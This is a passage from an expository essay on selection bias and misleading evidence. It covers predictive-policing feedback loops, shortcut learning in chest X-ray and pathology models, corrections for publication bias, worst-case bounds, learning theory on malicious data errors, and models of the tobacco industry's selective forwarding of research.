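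If the moon has no effect, 100 full-moon nights should include about five busy ones. A nurse who counts only those five, because they are the strong evidence, multiplies the odds in favour of a false theory by 2<sup>5</sup>, or 32. If she also counts the 95 quiet nights, which together multiply the odds by about 0.006, the odds fall to about a fifth of their starting value, as they should.

The first nurse interprets each busy night correctly, so checking the remembered nights one at a time would not reveal the mistake. The nurse would have to notice that supporting evidence turns up whether or not the theory is true. Compte argues that people often can't do this because they use the same habits of thought for many different questions. Judging the evidence in large batches reduces the bias, because a hundred quiet nights together are no longer weak evidence. A program that discards every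 item of evidence weaker than some threshold and adds up the rest can make the same mistake as the nurse.

### What the system chooses to observe

Some systems choose where to collect data and then learn from what they collect. Predictive policing programs, for example, use crime records to decide where to send patrols, and the patrols then produce more records. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) analyses the effects of this feedback.

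Their model has one officer and two districts, A and B. An urn contains a red ball for every recorded crime in A and a black ball for every recorded crime in B. Each day the officer draws a ball, puts it back, and patrols the matching district. If the officer finds a crime there, another ball of the same colour goes into the urn. The officer finds crimes at the true rate, so every record is accurate. In the simplest version, the two districts have the same crime rate.

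The fair outcome would be to split the patrols evenly. But the model's long-run share of patrols for district A is a random draw from a beta distribution, a bell-like or lopsided curve between 0 and 1 whose shape depends only on the numbers of red and black balls at the start:

$$\text{long-run share of A}\sim\text{Beta}(n_{\text{red}},\,n_{\text{black}})$$

If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, each colour's eventual share is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%. If the counts start at six crimes in A and four in B, perhaps by luck, A has a 75% chance of permanently getting more than half of the patrols. The split has only about a 20% chance of ending up within five points of even.

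More data will not correct this. The share moves a lot while the urn holds only a few balls and hardly at all once it holds thousands, so the effect of early luck becomes permanent. By then the records look reliable, because there are thousands of them and each district's share of recorded crime closely matches the program's prediction. The evidence of a problem is that officers find the same number of crimes per visit in both districts. An analyst can see this only if someone also recorded the visits on which the officer found nothing.

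When the crime rates differ, the model exaggerates the difference. Suppose a visit to A finds a crime 10% of the time and a visit to B 11% of the time. A proportional split would send 52% of patrols to B, but Ensign and colleagues prove that under the model B's share approaches 100%.

That proof is about the very long run. In the urn model, the number of records for B grows roughly as the number for A raised to the power 1.1. If A and B start with ten records each, the city would typically have to record hundreds of billions of crimes before B had 90% of them. With rates that close, early luck matters far more in practice than the runaway effect. If the rates are 10% and 20%, B typically reaches 90% after about 900 records, which is quite realistic.

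Residents' crime reports weaken the loop because they arrive regardless of where police patrol. If the districts have equal crime and their residents are equally likely to report it, any steady flow of reports eventually returns the patrols to an even split. If the crime rate is 10% in district A and 20% in the other district, A should get 33% of the patrols. Under Ensign and colleagues' formula, it gets 27% if the program weights residents' reports and officers' discoveries equally, and 9% if the reports get a tenth of the weight. If residents of one district are less willing to call the police, the reports will underrepresent crime there.

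PredPol, a program the Los Angeles police have used, is more complicated than an urn. After each crime, it temporarily raises the rate of crime it predicts nearby, much as earthquake models do for aftershocks. Ensign and colleagues describe a simulation by Lum and Isaac (2016), who ran PredPol on drug crime in Oakland using past police records and an artificial population of likely drug users based on public health data. PredPol kept sending police back to the same neighbourhoods, and its predictions diverged widely from the simulated crime rate.

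Employers and lenders have a similar problem. A hiring program gets data on how well applicants perform only if the company hires them, and a loan program gets data on whether applicants repay only if the bank lends to them. If such a program wrongly rejects everyone from some group, it will never receive the evidence that it was wrong.

### Traces of collection that look like the subject

A classifier learns whatever distinguishes the examples with one label from those with another. If the two groups came from different places, it may learn to recognise the places.

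Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several research teams published programs that seemed to detect the disease accurately in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, built similar programs to find out what such programs were detecting. As in the earlier work, the X-rays with COVID-19 and those without came from separate collections. The 408 positive images came from figures in scientific papers and other online sources, and the 112,120 negative ones from a single American hospital. A program could therefore predict the label perfectly from any consistent difference between the collections.

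The programs did well on new images from the same collections but lost half of their predictive performance on images from hospitals around Valencia, Spain. Maps of the parts of each image that affected the result often highlighted the edges of the image and the small letters that mark the patient's left or right side. When DeGrave and colleagues edited the images, swapping the side marker for one typical of the positive collection raised the predicted odds of COVID-19 significantly more than swapping random patches of the same size did. Moving the collarbones to the top edge of the image, a position more typical of the positive collection, also raised the odds.

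A hypothetical example shows why such a program fails elsewhere. Suppose one style of marker appears on 95% of the positive training images and 5% of the negative ones. In the training data, that style has a likelihood ratio of 19 for COVID-19, and the program learns to use it. A new hospital puts the same style on every X-ray, so the true likelihood ratio there is 1. If a patient there has a 10% chance of having the disease and the image shows nothing else of note, the program puts the chance at 68%.

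Collecting images more carefully may not be enough. DeGrave and colleagues also trained programs on the Spanish images, where both groups came from the same region and were published by the same research team. Those programs also did well on images from their own collection and badly on images from the other. Testing at an outside hospital can miss a shortcut too, because some shortcuts work in many places. If men are more likely to test positive at every hospital in the study, a program can score well by recognising men.

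Medical care also leaves traces in the data. *Look What the Probes Dragged In!*, a 2026 paper on shortcuts in the MedCLIP model, describes a typical example in X-rays of collapsed lungs. Many patients in these images already have a chest drain, a tube inserted to treat the condition. A program that looks for the tube can score well on such images, but it will be of little use to a patient whose collapsed lung nobody has noticed yet.

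These programs date from 2020, but newer models have related problems. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained two X-ray models at one American hospital and tested them at Stanford and at two hospitals in Hanoi. The models still ranked patients fairly well. The chance that the first model scored a patient with a condition higher than one without it fell only from 86% to 82% at Stanford, for the eight conditions that the model and the Stanford data shared. In Hanoi, the equivalent figure for ten conditions rose.

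The cut-off scores did not transfer well to Stanford. A model reports a condition when the score passes a cut-off, which the developers had chosen using data from the original hospital. At that hospital, the first model detected 42% of cases of fluid in the lungs. At Stanford it detected 0.8%, or one case out of 121. It still ranked those patients well, so a hospital that saw only the ranking results would not have known that the model was missing nearly every case.

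DeGrave and colleagues concluded that developers should have to explain what their models rely on before anyone uses them on patients. One common way is to show doctors a saliency map, like the ones that highlighted the side markers in the COVID-19 study. Chapagai and colleagues tested whether such maps could reveal which individual results were wrong. They measured how strongly each map concentrated on the chest, and found that adding this measure to the model's own confidence barely improved the detection of errors at any hospital. For one of the two models, results whose maps concentrated on the chest were slightly more likely to be wrong at the original hospital and slightly more likely to be right in Hanoi. Saliency maps may still help researchers spot possible shortcuts, which they can then test by editing images, as DeGrave and colleagues did.

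Models that analyse tissue samples also pick up traces of the hospital, because laboratories use different stains and scanners. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (de Jong et al., 2025) examined ten large models that developers use as a starting point for diagnostic programs. The models' internal descriptions of an image predicted its medical centre better than the type of cancer it showed. According to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), the centre could be predicted with 93–99% accuracy for all but one of the ten. *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology* (Kömen, de Jong et al., 2026) found the same kind of weakness in all 20 models it tested.

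A model can recognise which hospital an image came from and still classify the image correctly. Errors arise when the hospital is correlated with the diagnosis in the training data, for example because one centre supplied most of the cancers. De Jong and colleagues traced the errors of programs built on these models to images that resembled others from the same centre showing a different type of cancer. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) reports that the models whose descriptions depended more on biology lost less accuracy to shortcuts.

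### Questions to ask before using a dataset

Someone who did not collect the data can still ask how they were selected. The selection can make a dataset useless for one purpose but leave it excellent for another. Meng mentions American wage records that cover more than 90% of the workforce but leave out all federal employers. They would be a good source on private-sector pay but could not be used to study federal pay.

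1. What did a person, event or document have to go through to get into the data? It helps to write down every stage. The Census Household Pulse, for example, first left out the 19% of households for which the Census Bureau had no email address or mobile number, then drew a random sample of the rest, then lost everyone who didn't reply. One bad stage can be enough to spoil the result.
2. At each stage, could the thing being measured affect who or what gets through? If unvaccinated people are less likely to reply, the survey will overstate vaccination. If age affects who replies but has nothing to do with the answer, the loss of older people does no harm.
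3. Does the dataset include anything whose true value is known from elsewhere? A large mismatch shows that the data are not representative, and casts doubt on the other columns too. A match is weaker evidence, because a sample can be right about age and wrong about vaccination.
4. How many results did people obtain for each one that appears? A list that someone made before the results came in, such as a register of planned trials, can answer this. If there is no such list, the published results alone cannot show how many are missing.
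5. Did an earlier version of the system, or people following its advice, decide where to look? If so, the data should include the searches that found nothing, and ideally some that someone chose at random.
6. Can a program tell which source an item came from? *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends this as a concrete check for X-ray collections, and it works for text or sound as well. If the program succeeds, the next step is to compare how common each label is in each source. A source that supplies nearly all the examples of one label is a serious warning.
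7. What happened between the event and the recording? By the time someone takes an X-ray, writes a police report or archives a web page, a doctor, an officer or an editor may already have acted on a guess about the answer, and the record may contain traces of that guess.

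## Correct for selection, or bound the answer

A reasoner who suspects that selection has distorted the data can try to correct for it. Every method requires some assumption about the missing data. Strong assumptions give a single corrected number, while the weakest give only a range, which may be too wide to be useful.

### Reweighting

Suppose a population is half urban and half rural, but 80% of the people who answer a poll live in cities. Support for a policy is 70% among the urban respondents and 40% among the rural ones, so the raw result is 64%. Reweighting each group to its share of the population gives 55% (half of 70 plus half of 40). Each urban respondent then counts as 0.625 people and each rural one as 2.5.

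The result is noisier because a fifth of the respondents now carry half of the total weight. By a standard approximation, 1,000 respondents with these weights give about as much precision as 640 with equal weights. Reweighting also can't correct for a group in which nobody answered.

The corrected figure is right only if the people who answered in each area have the same opinions, on average, as those who didn't. Statisticians call this assumption "missing at random". It fails when opinion affects who answers. If supporters in both areas are twice as likely to answer as opponents, true support is only 39%, and weighting removes 9 points of a 25-point error. If opponents are twice as likely to answer, true support is 70%, and weighting moves the estimate further from it.

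The poll results are identical in all these cases, so they cannot show which one is true. Weighting by more characteristics helps only if those characteristics explain why some people don't answer. The large vaccine surveys were weighted and were still inaccurate.

### Modelling who answers

In the 1970s the economist James Heckman proposed jointly modelling the quantity of interest and how people get into the data. His approach suits problems such as estimating what wages people could earn when wages are recorded only for those with jobs.

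In Heckman's model, a person enters the data if some underlying inclination is strong enough. When few people answer a survey, those who do must have an unusually strong inclination to answer. If that inclination is correlated with the answer, their answers will be unusual too. Assuming that both follow bell curves,

$$\text{average among those who answer}=\mu+c\,\frac{\varphi(z)}{\Phi(z)}$$

Here μ is the true average, and *c* is the correlation between inclination and answer, multiplied by the standard deviation of the answers. Φ(*z*) is the response rate, and φ(*z*) is the height of the bell curve at *z*. The fraction, called the inverse Mills ratio, depends only on the response rate. It is 1.75 when 10% of people answer, 0.80 when half do and 0.20 when 90% do.

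Finding both μ and *c* requires two different response rates. Suppose an agency sends out a health questionnaire scored from 0 to 100 and picks people at random to receive reminders. Without reminders, 10% answer and their average score is 68.8. With reminders, 50% answer and the average is 64.0. The ratio is about 0.96 lower with reminders and the average is 4.8 lower, so *c* is 4.8 / 0.96, or 5. The ratio at a 50% response rate is 0.80, so the true average is 64 − 5 × 0.80, or 60, which is lower than either group's average.

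The method needs something like the reminders, which change who answers without changing what anyone would say. It also relies on the bell curve, which nobody can check among people who never answer. Without the reminders, the correction would depend entirely on that assumption.

### Correcting a published literature

A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies into one estimate, so selective publication can bias it. A common check is a funnel plot, which plots each study's result against its precision. Small studies should scatter widely around the true effect and large ones narrowly, forming a symmetrical funnel. If small studies with dull results go unpublished, one corner of the funnel is empty.

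Regression can use that asymmetry to correct the estimate. Suppose a treatment has a true effect of 0.20, and journals publish only positive, statistically significant results. Published studies will average 0.20 if their standard error is 0.05, 0.28 if it is 0.10, and 0.50 if it is 0.20. A method called PET fits a straight line to the results as a function of standard error and takes the line's value at a standard error of zero as the estimate. If the three groups of studies get equal weight, PET gives 0.09, which is too low. A related method, PEESE, uses the square of the standard error instead and gives 0.19.

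If the treatment did nothing, however, PET would correctly give zero, while PEESE would give 0.12. Analysts therefore use PET to test whether there is any effect, and switch to PEESE if the test finds one. *Modelling publication bias and p-hacking* (2019) notes that the two methods rest on an approximation involving the inverse Mills ratio, which also appears in Heckman's correction. Both methods can go wrong if small studies have larger effects for a real reason, such as more intensive treatment, because the funnel will then be lopsided even if every study was published.

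If most significant results only just pass the threshold, there is probably little or no effect. The p-curve method formally tests for this pattern using the p-value of each significant result (the probability of a result at least as extreme if there is no effect). An extended version estimates the size of the effect from the pattern of p-values. But *An overview of meta-analytic methods for economic research* (2024) points out that the p-curve provides neither a confidence interval nor a test for publication bias.

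Selection models with weight functions estimate how much more likely some results are to be published than others. Suppose a literature contains 30 significant positive results averaging 0.5 and 10 other results averaging 0.1, all equally precise. The plain average is 0.4. If significant positive results were five times as likely to be published, each of the other results should count five times, which lowers the average to 0.25.

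These models deal well with studies that go unpublished. *Modelling publication bias and p-hacking* finds that p-hacking is much harder to model. Researchers p-hack when they change the analysis until the result is significant, for example by dropping participants. This puts a wrong result into the literature instead of leaving a gap.

### How well the corrections recover the truth

In a simulation, researchers know the true effect because they chose it. *Correcting bias in meta-analyses* describes a large simulation by Evan Carter and colleagues, designed to resemble the psychology literature. None of the eight methods they compared, including PET-PEESE, p-curve and a selection model, was consistently best across conditions that differed in the true effect, the amount of publication bias and other factors.

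The blog post *Carter et al. (2019)* (2025) examines one of the simulated settings, in which the true effect was 0.20 standard deviations. PET-PEESE estimated 0.22 on average, but only 44% of its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value. The intervals were so narrow that even a small bias usually put the true value outside them.

On real data, the methods can estimate effects in opposite directions. Carter and colleagues also analysed studies of ego depletion, the theory that using self-control on one task leaves people with less of it for the next. PET-PEESE gave an average effect of −0.27, and the selection model gave +0.33. The estimates differed less in *Publication bias and p-hacking in the effect of COVID-19 on learning* (2026), where the uncorrected average was −0.14. The selection model's estimate was much closer to that figure than PEESE's, and a test based on the model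 found no significant publication bias.

Simulations also depend on the kind of selection researchers program into them. *Living Synthetic Benchmarks* (2025) lists major simulation studies of these methods. Some selected results by significance, others by direction or by leaving out the most extreme ones. A method may do well in a simulation mainly because its assumptions match the kind of selection the researchers chose.

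Researchers can test corrections for publication bias on real data by comparing corrected meta-analyses with large replications. In *Comparing Meta-Analyses and Pre-Registered Multiple Labs Replication Projects*, Kvarven, Strømland and Johannesson compared meta-analyses with preregistered, multi-laboratory replications on 15 topics in psychology. The meta-analyses gave effects about three times as large as the replications did. Several corrections left most of the gap, and Kvarven and colleagues concluded that the corrections were ineffective.

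In *The puzzling relationship between multi-laboratory replications and meta-analyses of the published literature*, Lewis, Mathur and colleagues (2022) object that this conclusion assumes publication bias caused the gap. They tried a much harsher correction on 13 of the meta-analyses, discarding every significant result in the expected direction and averaging the rest. This lowered the mean effect from 0.39 to 0.17, but 62% of the meta-analyses still gave a larger effect than the replication.

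Lewis and colleagues suggest that the original researchers may have adapted their materials to their participants. In one study, for example, non-Muslim British students imagined meeting a British Muslim. Nearly all the replication sites also used "Muslim" as the outside group, although prejudice against Muslims probably varied across the sites' nine countries. In another case, two of the authors replicated an experiment whose original effect was 1.49. Their first attempt gave 0.17, but they got 0.71 after removing a few minor differences from the original method.

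The harsh correction may not remove all the bias from p-hacking, though. It assumes that publication favours significant results but does not favour larger effects among nonsignificant ones. If researchers choose their most favourable analysis even when it falls short of significance, the nonsignificant results are inflated too.

The meta-analyses were still informative about which effects were larger, because their estimates correlated at 0.72 with those of the replications. The line that Lewis and colleagues fitted predicts a replication effect of about 0.14 for a meta-analytic effect of 0.40. The line is a rough guide because it is based on only 15 topics, but it can be used without knowing why the estimates differ.

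### Negative controls

Another way to measure bias is to apply the same method where the true effect is known to be zero. Any effect measured there is an error. For instance, the developer of a program that detects pneumonia could black out the lungs in each X-ray. If the program still detected pneumonia accurately, it would be relying on something other than the lungs.

Allan Crossman's post *Parapsychology* proposes using research on psychic powers as a control group for science. If psychic powers don't exist, every positive finding in the field is false, and the rate of such findings shows how often accepted methods produce false results.

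Scott Alexander (2014), in *The Control Group Is Out Of Control*, applies this idea to a meta-analysis in which the psychologist Daryl Bem and colleagues combined 90 experiments on precognition from 33 laboratories. Chance alone would produce a result this strong about once in 8 billion attempts. The funnel plot was symmetrical, and the p-curve had the shape expected from a real effect. Alexander, who thinks the conclusion is false, argues that such checks guard against mistaking noise for a signal, but that if the experiments share a flaw that produces a signal, larger samples and more replications only strengthen that signal.

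He describes an experiment that isolated such a signal. Marilyn Schlitz, who believed in psychic powers, and Richard Wiseman, who did not, had been getting conflicting results on whether people can sense someone staring at them over a video link. They ran the experiment together in one laboratory, with the same equipment and procedure, and randomly divided the sessions between them. Schlitz's sessions produced strong evidence of an effect and Wiseman's produced none. Nobody established why, but a reader who knew only about Schlitz's sessions would have had no reason to suspect her influence.

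A control also lets us estimate *e*, the chance of a positive report when the claim is false. If 40% of studies of a non-existent effect are positive, one positive result from a similar study elsewhere can multiply the odds that its claim is true by at most 2.5.

This calculation works only if the other field has the same error rate, which critics of the parapsychology argument dispute. Ken Arromdee, commenting on Alexander's post, suggested that parapsychologists may be worse researchers. Alexander replied that he meant the control group as a metaphor and would not use it to calculate an error rate. He thinks the mistakes of the best parapsychologists can still show other scientists what to improve. Arromdee answered that those mistakes might be rare in other fields. Another commenter, Johann, defended parapsychologists, citing a comparison in which their journals met several standards of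 good science more often than mainstream journals did.

The control's true effect also has to be zero. Crossman accepted the criticism that some phenomena once counted as parapsychology turned out to be real, and anyone who believes Bem's results will reject the control altogether. A sham treatment given by the same staff in the same laboratory avoids most of these objections and is much more likely to share the biases of the study it is used to check.

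### Worst-case bounds

If no assumption about the missing data seems safe, the reasoner can consider every possibility. Suppose 25% of people answer a survey and 60% of them say yes. The known yes answers make up 15% of the population. If everyone else would have said no, the true share is 15%, and if everyone else would have said yes, it is 90%. In general,

$$f\,p\;\leq\;\text{true share}\;\leq\;f\,p+(1-f)$$

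where *f* is the response rate and *p* the share of respondents who say yes. The lecture notes *Partial Identification* point out that the width of such an interval equals the missing share, here 75 points. A larger survey with the same response rate would leave it just as wide.

The economist Charles Manski developed this approach. Horowitz and Manski (1995) applied it to survey non-response, arguing that bounds avoid the untestable assumptions about missing data that a single answer usually requires. Statisticians had considered the idea decades earlier, but William Cochran gave up on it because the bounds were often too wide to be useful. When only one adult in a thousand answers, the bounds run from almost 0% to almost 100%.

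With a high response rate, the bounds can settle a question. If 90% of people answer and 60% of them say yes, the true share is between 54% and 64%, so a majority would say yes however the rest answered. With the same 60% saying yes, the response rate has to exceed about 83% to guarantee a majority. Averages are harder to bound when the quantity has no upper limit, because a few missing billionaires could make the average income almost any size.

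A modest assumption can narrow the range. If non-respondents are no more likely than respondents to say yes, the upper bound in the first survey falls from 90% to 60%. *Copas-Jackson-type bounds for publication bias over a general class of selection models* (2025) applies the same approach to publication bias, calculating the worst case over a broad class of selection models instead of choosing one.

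These bounds allow for missing answers but not for false ones, which need separate bounds based on how much of the data could be corrupt. They also don't account for chance variation, so a small survey needs wider bounds.

### The tilt that would overturn a conclusion

Between assuming that there is no selection and allowing for any amount of it, a reasoner can ask how much selection would change the conclusion. López, Bowers and Gajardo Cooper (2026), in *Two fully specified Bayes factors for hypothesis testing and sensitivity analysis*, do this for process tracing, in which political scientists use documents and interviews to work out what caused an event. Their tilt factor, ω, is how many times easier it is to find an item that favours a theory than one that counts against it. If a share θ of all the evidence is favourable, the share among the items found will be

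$$q=\frac{\omega\theta}{\omega\theta+1-\theta}$$

The tilt multiplies the odds that an item is favourable. With a tilt of 3, evenly balanced evidence (θ = 0.5) gives *q* = 0.75, so a researcher who finds 20 items should expect 15 to be favourable.

Suppose either 75% or 50% of the evidence is favourable, and a search finds 15 favourable items out of 20. If favourable and unfavourable items were equally easy to find, the likelihood ratio is about 14 in favour of 75%. If favourable items were three times as easy to find, a 75% share should have produced about 18 of them, and the ratio is about 6 in favour of 50%. The result supports both shares equally if favourable items were 1.8 times as easy to find. The researcher can then report that 15 of 20 items were favourable, and that this supports the 75% share unless favourable items were more than 1.8 times as easy to find.

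López and colleagues compare two broader hypotheses, that most of the evidence favours the theory and that at most half does, and require a likelihood ratio of at least 20. They applied their method to six published studies, using two AI coders to classify the evidence. One coder resolved doubtful items in favour of the author's theory and the other in favour of the rival, and the analysis counted only items on which they agreed. The table shows how much tilt would bring the ratio below 20 in four of the studies.

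| What the study explains | Items for and against | Tilt in the main analysis | Tilt in the supplement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia's turn against fringe claims | 12 and 0 | 5.49 | 5.49 |
| Mass killings in 1960s Indonesia | 14 and 3 | 6.55 | 1.74 |
| A Catholic party in 19th-century Prussia | 8 and 2 | 2.79 | 1.14 |
| Peaceful land reform in Scandinavia | 9 and 3 | 2.43 | 1.01 |

The main analysis treats the last three studies as searches of small, closed archives in which, if the theory is right, only one more document remained to be found. The supplement treats the documents as draws from a large pool, which makes the same counts much weaker evidence. The Scandinavian study's ratio is then 20.67 before any tilt, so almost any tilt brings it below 20. Anyone reporting a tilt should therefore also report the threshold and the assumptions about what the search missed.

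Giving one item extra weight can hide this fragility. In a hypothetical example with the same nine items for and three against, López and colleagues count one revealing memo as ten items. If the documents are treated as draws from a large pool, the researcher's choice of weight raises the tilt needed to overturn the conclusion from 1.01 to 7.57.

The tilt factor can also narrow worst-case bounds. In the survey where 25% responded and 60% of respondents said yes, suppose neither side was more than twice as likely to respond as the other. The true share of yes is then between 43% and 75%, instead of 15% and 90%. A true share of 15% would require a tilt factor of 8.5.

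The calculation does not show how large the tilt was. A reasoner can estimate it by running the same search on a question where the evidence is known to be balanced, or by reading a random sample of the archive and comparing it with what the search found. Past errors also give some idea of what size is plausible. For example, the Delphi–Facebook survey's error in May 2021 corresponds to a tilt of about 2.2.

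## Decide whether someone is trying to mislead you

Corrections for selection depend on the source of the distortion behaving the same way after the reasoner starts correcting for it, but an adversary can adapt. If a program discards readings more than 3 °C from the average, a broken thermometer will keep failing as before, but an owner who knows the rule can keep every false reading within 3 °C of the average.

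An adversary can also choose where the errors go. Suppose a system holds ten documents on each of 1,000 questions, and 1% of the 10,000 documents are wrong. If the errors fall at random, the chance that most of the documents on a given question are wrong is about 1 in 5 billion. An adversary with the same 100 wrong documents could make all ten documents wrong on ten of the questions. Someone who audited a random sample would find an error rate of about 1% in both cases.

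Signs of quality lose their value when deceivers learn to imitate them. If 80% of accurate websites and 20% of inaccurate ones list their references, a list of references has a likelihood ratio of 4. If deceivers add references until 80% of the inaccurate sites have them too, the ratio falls to 1.

A perfect track record can raise the probability of deception, because a source planning one important lie can answer everything else honestly. Suppose a source has answered 100 routine questions correctly. A careless source that errs 10% of the time would do that about once in 38,000 attempts, so the record practically rules out carelessness. But an honest source that errs 1% of the time would do it only 37% of the time, while a source saving its lie for later would make sure to do it every time. If the probability of such a deceiver was 2% beforehand, and the source is otherwise honest with a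 1% error rate, the perfect record raises it to about 5%. The record is better evidence of honesty if it includes questions on which the source would have gained by lying.

### Random and malicious errors in learning theory

Learning theory is the mathematical study of what programs can learn from examples. In *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, Kearns and Li contrast errors chosen by an adversary with a milder kind that Angluin and Laird had studied, in which every label is equally likely to be wrong. Angluin and Laird showed that an efficient program can learn some useful types of rule to any desired accuracy, as long as fewer than half of the labels are wrong.

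Suppose 40% of the labels are wrong at random, and a program has to choose between the true rule and a rival that gives a different answer on one example in ten. On those disputed examples, the labels agree with the true rule 60% of the time. With about 1,300 examples, 130 of them disputed, the true rule has a 99% chance of matching more labels than its rival. If 49% of the labels are wrong, the program needs about 135,000 examples for the same chance. If exactly half are wrong, the labels give no information about which rule is true, and no number of examples is enough.

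In the malicious model, an adversary supplies a certain share of the examples and can make them anything at all. The adversary knows the true rule and everything the program has worked out so far, and has unlimited computing power. Kearns and Li proved that no program can then guarantee an error below *e* once the contamination share, the fraction of the data that may be arbitrarily wrong, reaches

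$$\frac{e}{1+e}$$

For an error of 10%, this is one example in eleven. The theorem holds for almost any set of possible rules, no matter how many examples the program has or how long it runs.

The proof constructs two worlds that look the same to the program. For example, a spam filter might learn from messages labeled as spam or legitimate. In the "invoice world", 90% of spam is lottery scams and 10% is invoices, while newsletters are legitimate. In the "newsletter world", the other 10% of spam is newsletters, and invoices are legitimate. The adversary supplies one example in eleven, adding newsletters to the spam examples in the invoice world and invoices in the newsletter world.

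| Type of message | Share of real spam, invoice world | Share of real spam, newsletter world | Share of spam examples, either world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery scams | 90% | 90% | 81.8% |
| Invoices | 10% | 0% | 9.1% |
| Newsletters | 0% | 10% | 9.1% |

The adversary does the same to the legitimate examples. Personal letters make up 90% of the real legitimate messages, and the rest are newsletters or invoices, depending on the world. To misclassify fewer than 10% of the messages it should block and fewer than 10% of those it should accept, the filter has to block invoices and accept newsletters in the invoice world, and do the opposite in the newsletter world. The examples are the same in both worlds, so any filter will fail in at least one. Collecting more examples only makes the estimates of the percentages in the last column more precise. An adversary who controls more than one example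 in eleven can produce the same percentages by supplying honest examples part of the time.

Kearns and Li also show that a program with enough examples can keep its error below *e* if the contamination share is less than a quarter of *e*. It does this by choosing the rule that disagrees with the fewest examples, although finding that rule may take impractically long. The table compares the two kinds of error.

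| Share of bad examples | Random wrong labels: error with unlimited data | Malicious: no program can guarantee less than | Malicious: fewest disagreements guarantees about |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | approaches 0 | 1.0% | 4% |
| 5% | approaches 0 | 5.3% | 20% |
| 10% | approaches 0 | 11% | 40% |

The same contrast holds in more recent models. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) notes that in several adversarial models, the share of corrupted examples is essentially the lowest error any program can reach.

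Learning from only one kind of example, as a fraud detector trained only on confirmed frauds would, is much riskier. Some rules require several yes-or-no features to be present at once. Kearns and Li prove that a program learning such a rule from positive examples alone can tolerate contamination in less than *e*/(*n* − 1) of them, where *e* is the target error and *n* is the number of features the rule might use. With 21 features and a target error of 10%, the limit is half a percent.

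The theorem applies when the adversary can tamper with any part of the evidence, so a small sample that the adversary can't touch may be enough to get around it. If the operator of the spam filter draws 44 legitimate messages at random and checks them personally, there is a 99% chance of finding at least one newsletter if the invoice world is real, or at least one invoice if the newsletter world is real. Either would let the operator tell which it is, which would be impossible even with a million more examples from the compromised source.

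### Misleading people with true results

An adversary may be able to mislead you without inserting any false evidence. In December 1953, after research had linked smoking to cancer, the heads of six American tobacco companies agreed to counter it with other research. They set up a research committee, which in 1954 sent nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policy makers a pamphlet emphasising research that favoured the industry. The historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway call this the "tobacco strategy". *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) uses a mathematical model to test whether it could work.

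In the model, scientists compare an old treatment, A, which works half the time, with a new treatment, B. They know B is either slightly better or slightly worse than A. Each scientist starts with a random degree of belief in B. Those who favour B test it in every round, share their results with colleagues, and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. Policy makers run no tests and start out doubtful about B. They hear directly from some of the scientists and from a propagandist, who sees every result but forwards only those in which B succeeded less than half the time.

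When studies are small, the propagandist has plenty of misleading results to choose from. If B really works 60% of the time, 17% of ten-trial studies will have fewer than five successes and another 20% will have exactly five, so 37% will fail to favour B. With a hundred trials per study, only 1.7% will have fewer than 50 successes, and 2.7% will fail to favour B.

Suppose scientists run 100 ten-trial studies of B and get 600 successes. If B's success rate must be either 60% or 40%, each success multiplies the odds that it is 60% by 1.5, and each failure divides them by 1.5. The full set of results multiplies the odds by 1.5<sup>200</sup>, or about 10<sup>35</sup>. The propagandist might forward only 17 of these studies, with real results that total 61 successes and 109 failures. Someone who saw only these studies and took them at face value would divide the odds by 1.5<sup>48</sup>, or about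 280 million.

Direct reports from scientists counteract the propagandist's reports. The table shows what share of scientists a policy maker must hear from directly for their reports to outweigh the propagandist's on average. It assumes that every scientist is testing B.

| How often B works | Trials per study | Studies with fewer than half successes | Share of scientists the policy maker must hear from |
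|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10 | 17% | 24% |
| 60% | 100 | 1.7% | 0.4% |
| 55% | 10 | 26% | 79% |
| 55% | 100 | 13% | 8% |

In these figures, a result counts twice if it arrives from both a scientist and the propagandist. Weatherall and colleagues defend this as realistic, because repetition makes evidence more persuasive. When they removed the double counting, the propagandist had less influence but the pattern was similar.

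In many of the simulations, the policy makers became nearly certain that A was better while every scientist became more than 99% sure of B. Adding scientists often made this worse if the policy makers still heard from the same number of them, because the extra scientists produced more misleading results for the propagandist to forward. Long debates help scientists avoid settling on the wrong answer too early, but they also give the propagandist more time, which can do harm if the propagandist has more influence than the scientists.

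The propagandist can also pay for research and publish only the favourable results, which is deliberate publication bias. This works best with the smallest possible studies. If B works 60% of the time, a single study with 1,000 trials will almost certainly favour B, so the propagandist can't use it. A thousand studies with one trial each will include about 400 failures, and publishing only those makes it look as though B never works. Weatherall and colleagues argue that forwarding other people's results is often the better strategy, since it costs less and is harder to detect.

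The modelers acknowledge that a model can't establish how much the tobacco strategy delayed action on smoking. The policy makers in their model are also easier to mislead than Bayes' rule requires, because they update correctly on what each study found but ignore why they are hearing about it.

### How to read a source that wants to persuade

Yudkowsky argues that when a source filters the evidence, the reasoner should update both on what the source shows and on the fact that the source chose to show it. In the tobacco model, this can reverse the conclusion. Suppose a policy maker knows that scientists have run 100 ten-trial studies and that the propagandist forwards every one with fewer than five successes. The propagandist forwards 17. The other 83 must each have had at least five successes, which has a probability of 83% if B works 60% of the time and 37% if it works 40% of the time. Each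 missing study therefore has a likelihood ratio of 2.27 in favour of B. The 83 missing studies and the 17 forwarded ones multiply the odds in favour of B by about 10<sup>21</sup>, even though every study the policy maker has seen counts against it.

To make this calculation, the policy maker has to know how many studies there were and how the propagandist chose among them. Without that information, the policy maker can still make a rough estimate by asking what the propagandist would have sent if B were worse than A. If the propagandist would have sent a similar-looking set of 17 studies, the set is almost worthless as evidence.

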